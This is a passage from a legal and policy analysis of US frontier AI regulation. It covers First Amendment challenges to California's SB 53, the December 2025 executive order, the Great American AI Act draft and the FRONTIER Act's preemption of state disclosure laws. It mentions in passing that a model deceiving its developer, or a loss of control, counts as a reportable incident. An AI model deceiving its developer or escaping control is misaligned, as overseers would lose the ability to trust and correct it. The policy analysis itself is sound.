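| Confidential incident report | Report to a regulator | Fairly low |
| Frontier AI framework | X's moderation policies and climate-risk reports | High |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk | Climate-risk reports | Highest |

**Release dates and test results.** A release date is a fact about a product, and publishing it takes almost no effort. A test result, such as a model completing 40 of 100 hacking tasks, is also a fact. The disclosure becomes more debatable if the company must explain what the score means for the risk of a real attack. xAI's own motion would help California here. The company argued that reports on how models perform are far more useful to consumers than information about data, and it criticized AB 2013 for not requiring developers to warn the public about risks.

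Assessments of catastrophic risk resemble the reports required by SB 261. Skadden's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins California Corporate Climate Risk Disclosure Law* (2025) describes that law as requiring companies to publish their climate-related financial risks and how they are reducing them. SB 53's risk summaries and frameworks also cover both risks and safeguards. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, so a court might not consider a company's assessment factual or uncontroversial.

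California would have some good counterarguments. SB 53 concerns dangers from the developer's own product, and information about those dangers fits more naturally within commercial speech than information about how climate change might affect a company's finances, which SB 261 covered. SB 53 also lets a developer conclude that its model poses little risk. But that freedom may not be enough, since X could also choose its own definition of hate speech.

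If a court applied strict scrutiny, California could argue that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. It would have more trouble showing that the public needs to read the assessments. SB 53 already requires developers to give Cal OES confidential summaries of risks from internal use, so a company could argue that the state should collect all risk assessments that way. California would have to explain what publication adds, such as letting researchers find mistakes that officials miss.

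**Confidential reports.** Bernal distinguished laws that make a company speak directly to the public from those that make it report to the government. This distinction helps defend the duty to report incidents to Cal OES, particularly because those reports concern specific events. But it does not fully protect that duty, because the law that X challenged also required companies to report to the state, which then published the reports.

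The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so California could probably enforce SB 53's ban on false statements against a company whose marketing described a safety test it never ran. Enforcing the ban against an executive's opinion about AI risk in an interview would be harder.

SB 53 is less exposed to a trade-secret claim because developers can redact the documents they publish. Sokhansanj calls such redaction provisions a "safety valve." xAI would also struggle to argue that it could not understand its own framework, but it could still challenge undefined terms such as "material modification."

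Transformer warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten New York's and Illinois's laws. Companies would cite the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in those states, although federal courts there would not have to follow it. Illinois's law could raise a separate legal question because it requires developers to publish an outside auditor's criticism.

Instead of suing first to test SB 53, a company could wait until the attorney general sought penalties for a missing or inadequate risk assessment and then argue that the state had no right to require one.

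## Attempts to replace state laws with a federal standard

President Trump and members of Congress from both parties have tried to replace state AI laws with one national standard. As of early December 2026, they had not displaced any state's frontier disclosure law. The most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require more disclosure than California does in several respects, but it would stop states from enforcing their own rules on the same subjects.

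### How federal law can override a state statute

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. Federal law here means the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress, and regulations that agencies issue under authority from Congress. An executive order mainly instructs the president's own officials. It does not override state statutes unless it rests on an existing power to do so.

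Congress can override state laws expressly, by stating which ones it displaces. Courts sometimes find that it did so by implication, for example when a company cannot obey both the state and the federal law. Neither kind of override currently applies to SB 53, because Congress has not passed a competing statute.

An agency can override state law only within the authority Congress gave it. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, it also tried to ban states from adopting their own. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in 2019 because the FCC lacked the authority to impose it. California's net neutrality law later survived a separate challenge.

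Courts can also block a state law that violates the Constitution. The administration argues that some state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce by regulating beyond their borders. That argument looks weak against SB 53. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The First Amendment is a more serious threat to SB 53, as the climate ruling showed.

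### The order of December 11, 2025

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives several agencies separate instructions. It names only one state law, a Colorado statute on algorithmic discrimination, and does not mention SB 53. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order.

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create a litigation task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department set it up in January 2026. In April the department joined xAI's suit against the Colorado law. As of early December, the department was not publicly known to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

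The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and refer some of them to the task force. The list had to include laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. This category seems aimed at laws like SB 53 and AB 2013. Being listed would not make a law invalid, because a court would still have to decide that.

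**Funding conditions.** States with listed laws would lose the part of their money from a federal broadband program that is not needed for building networks, though only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." Agencies also had to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. A state could keep its law and still qualify by agreeing not to enforce it while receiving the money. If California agreed to this, SB 53 would remain law but the state could not enforce it during that time. Congress controls federal spending, so whether agencies may impose such conditions depends on each program's statute.

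The order directed the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC's deadline was 90 days after Commerce published its list, so a delay at Commerce would delay the FCC. The standard would also face the problem of limited statutory authority that defeated the FCC's net neutrality rules, since Congress gave the agency power over communications networks, not AI models.

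The order separately asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that make models change truthful answers. SB 53 does not require models to change their answers, so this instruction hardly affects it.

Trump's order required his advisers to draft legislation for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. The draft had to spare laws on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI, but the order made no such exception for laws on catastrophic risk. The White House published a framework for this legislation in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework says that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on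 fraud and consumer protection.

By December 2026, none of these instructions had removed a frontier developer's duty to disclose. The threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may have made some legislators more cautious, but it did not stop New York or Illinois.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of a federal AI bill on June 4, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's disclosure duties closely follow the state laws. Large frontier developers would publish frameworks, and all frontier developers would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to CAISI. The deadlines would match California's.

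Some definitions differ. An incident would not have to cause harm, but a model's deception of its developer would no longer be listed as one. Companies with revenue of $50 million or less would not count as frontier developers.

Large developers would also have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" every six months. The organization would check whether the developer had complied and judge whether its safeguards were adequate. Illinois's auditors do not have to judge adequacy.

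Federal and state attorneys general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each day of a violation would count separately, whereas SB 53 leaves open whether it does.

In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) presents this as raising the leading state laws to nationwide standards. According to Roll Call, her office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" and listed AB 2013 as preempted. The draft does not distinguish between federalized and preempted laws.

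Distinguishing between developing a model and using it would also be hard. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would be fairly safe from preemption, but a law that required them to train or test the chatbot differently before release might not be.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it in that form. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

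### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors revised the draft for seven weeks and introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, a referral to two House committees on July 23, and no later action as of September.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security to write the rules and receive companies' reports. It defines a large frontier developer as one that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A well-funded laboratory with modest sales could qualify, although California's law would leave it in the lower tier.

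The under secretary could raise the thresholds for revenue, spending and computing power but not lower them. If companies learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

#### Where it is stricter than SB 53

The under secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks. California has no such minimum. The effect of the change would depend on what the under secretary required.

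A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Stolen model weights or a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its July break-in. Developers that published a safety document with redactions would also have to send the government an unredacted copy, while SB 53 only requires them to keep the unredacted copy.

Smaller frontier developers could also face penalties, which would close a gap in all three state laws. As in the June draft, the maximum would be $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation.

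Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks, much as Illinois will require from 2028. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verification organization. The organization would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, and the company would publish a redacted copy of each report.

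Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an assessor values the benefits at $20 billion and considers a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the probability of disaster is 1%, which makes the expected harm $10 billion, but fails at 3%, which makes it $30 billion. Nobody can measure such a probability precisely, so assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. The test resembles xAI's December 2025 framework, which also allowed benefits to outweigh risks, but under the bill someone outside the company would make the judgment.

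#### Where it is weaker

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them. The FRONTIER Act's main ban covers only knowingly false statements in transparency reports. The bill separately penalizes false information in a large developer's registration, and material misrepresentations or omissions in the reports that very large developers send the under secretary after each outside assessment. None of the bill's provisions would cover a misleading blog post.

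A company could also delay publishing a transparency report if it released a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons. It would have to give the report to the under secretary at release, but the public might wait months for it. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer must publish the report even if it releases the model confidentially to only one outside customer.

The bill omits the June draft's whistleblower protections. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this odd, because the bill creates a channel for the public, including employees, to report incidents. An employee who used it could lose their job for doing so. State protections would probably survive, because the bill does not list whistleblowing among the subjects it preempts, but they vary considerably.

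The new office might also struggle to do its work. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that the bill authorizes no budget or special hiring powers for it. The registration fees would cover only the cost of registration. Finding an under secretary, hiring experts and writing several sets of rules within 180 days would be difficult even with enough money.

#### What it would take from the states

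The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting, or disclosure about catastrophic risk. This preemption has no end date, unlike the June draft's.

The word "new" is ambiguous, and a state might argue that it protects duties that existed before the federal law. However, the bill also stops states from enforcing such duties, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. A court would probably conclude that Congress meant to displace these laws.

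The bill could leave a gap between state and federal duties because its section on state laws has no transition period, while the federal framework duty would begin a year after enactment. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, California might immediately lose the power to enforce its framework requirement, and the federal one would not start until March 1, 2028. The federal incident reporting system might not open until late August 2027. Congress could close the gap by letting each state duty continue until its federal replacement begins.

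State attorneys general could choose to receive federal incident reports and sue companies for violations. But if the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. A federal suit that moved slowly or sought only modest remedies could therefore delay a state case seeking stronger ones.

The bill might still leave states some power over how companies build models. The three areas it covers are disclosure, checking and reporting, so a state could perhaps require strong security for model weights. But the state could not make a developer tell it about that security or let an auditor inspect it, at least where the purpose was to limit catastrophic risk, and without such checks the requirement would be of little use.

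#### How critics responded

The narrower preemption won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to Capitol Releases, which also carries a statement from Caleb Knapp of Secure AI Now calling the act "the strongest federal frontier bill to date." ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was less favorable.

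### The Senate draft and the November House plans

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. According to Stan's account of a September Reuters report, the bill would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court.

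The negotiators had not published a text, so it is unclear what companies would have to disclose. The draft would override state AI laws, but the reported terms do not show how broadly. There was also a dispute over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify models.

Two House plans from November 2026 would instead keep stronger state laws. Under such a law, Congress sets a national minimum, as it does for wages, and states may require more. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline.

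### Which state duties would survive

The table covers the two bills by Obernolte and Trahan. "Replaced" means that a similar federal duty would take over.

| Current state duty or protection | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and transparency reports | Replaced | Replaced |
| Incident reports to state agencies | Replaced | Replaced; state attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports |
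| Summaries of risk from internal use | Replaced | Replaced |
| Registration in New York and Illinois | Probably displaced, with no federal version | Replaced |
| Yearly audits in Illinois | Replaced, with a check of adequacy added | Replaced, with a check of adequacy for very large developers |
| Whistleblower protections in AI laws | Probably replaced | Probably survive |
| Training-data summaries under AB 2013 | Displaced | Probably survive |
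| General consumer protection law | Survives | Survives |

AB 2013 would probably survive the FRONTIER Act because the training data summaries it requires do not concern catastrophic risk. States have relied on consumer protection law in their suits against xAI and OpenAI, and they could probably still bring such cases under either bill. However, a company might argue that a claim about its model testing was really an attempt to regulate development.

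### One national rule or several state laws

Supporters of preemption want companies to face one set of rules. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backed the FRONTIER Act as an alternative to "a fifty-state patchwork," according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office. Differing laws are especially hard on startups, according to the December order.

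This argument is weaker than it sounds for frontier disclosure, because a developer can obey all three state laws with one framework and one transparency report, and few startups have enough revenue to face the main duties. The argument would become stronger if more states adopted conflicting rules, for example if one state required a company to publish test details that another required it to keep secret.

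National security is a better reason for a federal law. Federal agencies have classified information about foreign hackers and weapons, and CAISI already tests models in classified settings. Federal agencies could also review incident reports from every company together. These advantages support requiring companies to send safety reports to the federal government, but they don't justify ending reports to California.

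Opponents say preemption would replace duties that already bind companies with ones that may be weaker. Carson sees state legislators as a backstop while Congress has stalled on technology. SB 53 has been in force for most of a year, but the White House's accord and testing schemes are voluntary. A federal law would also depend heavily on one administration's willingness to enforce it, which is a reasonable worry given CAISI's recent loss of independence and the secrecy around the White House's testing framework.

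Preemption would also affect future state laws. California's November recommendations include mandatory outside testing and wider incident reporting, both of which the FRONTIER Act would reserve for the federal government. If a new kind of incident exposed a flaw in the federal rules, California could not correct it for companies operating in the state. The under secretary could update some requirements, but changing the bill's main definitions would require another act of Congress.

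The FRONTIER Act's disclosure duties are mostly better than SB 53's, so it is hard to defend state law across the board. Congress could enact those duties without overriding stronger state laws, though a small number of very large companies would then have to do some duplicate reporting. Republican negotiators might not accept this, since preemption is what many of them most want from a bill.

### What developers have proposed

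OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law on June 2, 2026, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. The company called its approach "reverse federalism," meaning that Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A company that already complies with SB 53 would then have uniform rules and few new duties.

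Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed heavier regulation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal companies would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

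David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes rules that serve the companies they are meant to restrain, for example by making it too expensive for newcomers to compete.

The charge of regulatory capture deserves attention because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new rival can. A mandatory wait might also help whichever company was ahead when it began. But the plan would burden Anthropic and its largest competitors first, and revenue and spending thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act could exempt newcomers. The details of a plan are better evidence of capture than the fact that a company proposed it.

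Companies can also benefit from weak regulation. A federal law with vague duties and broad preemption would free large developers from stricter state rules, but small rivals below the thresholds would gain almost nothing. Legislators therefore have as much reason to examine a developer's support for preemption as its support for new safety duties.

### After the November 2026 elections

The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections makes a broad ban on state AI laws less likely. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) concludes that the elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

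Any bill that has not become law expires when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and the Senate negotiators would need to start with a new bill. The new Congress can reuse the texts, but its committees will have new members and priorities.

Democrats still can't pass a law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump could veto one that left state laws in place. Republicans will need Democratic votes to preempt state laws. The most likely compromise is narrow preemption in return for stronger federal duties, roughly as in the FRONTIER Act. Democrats will be in a better position to insist on whistleblower protections or on letting states keep stronger rules.

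Delay also helps the states. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress begins. By the time it votes on preemption, large developers will probably have registered in both states and become used to filing reports there.
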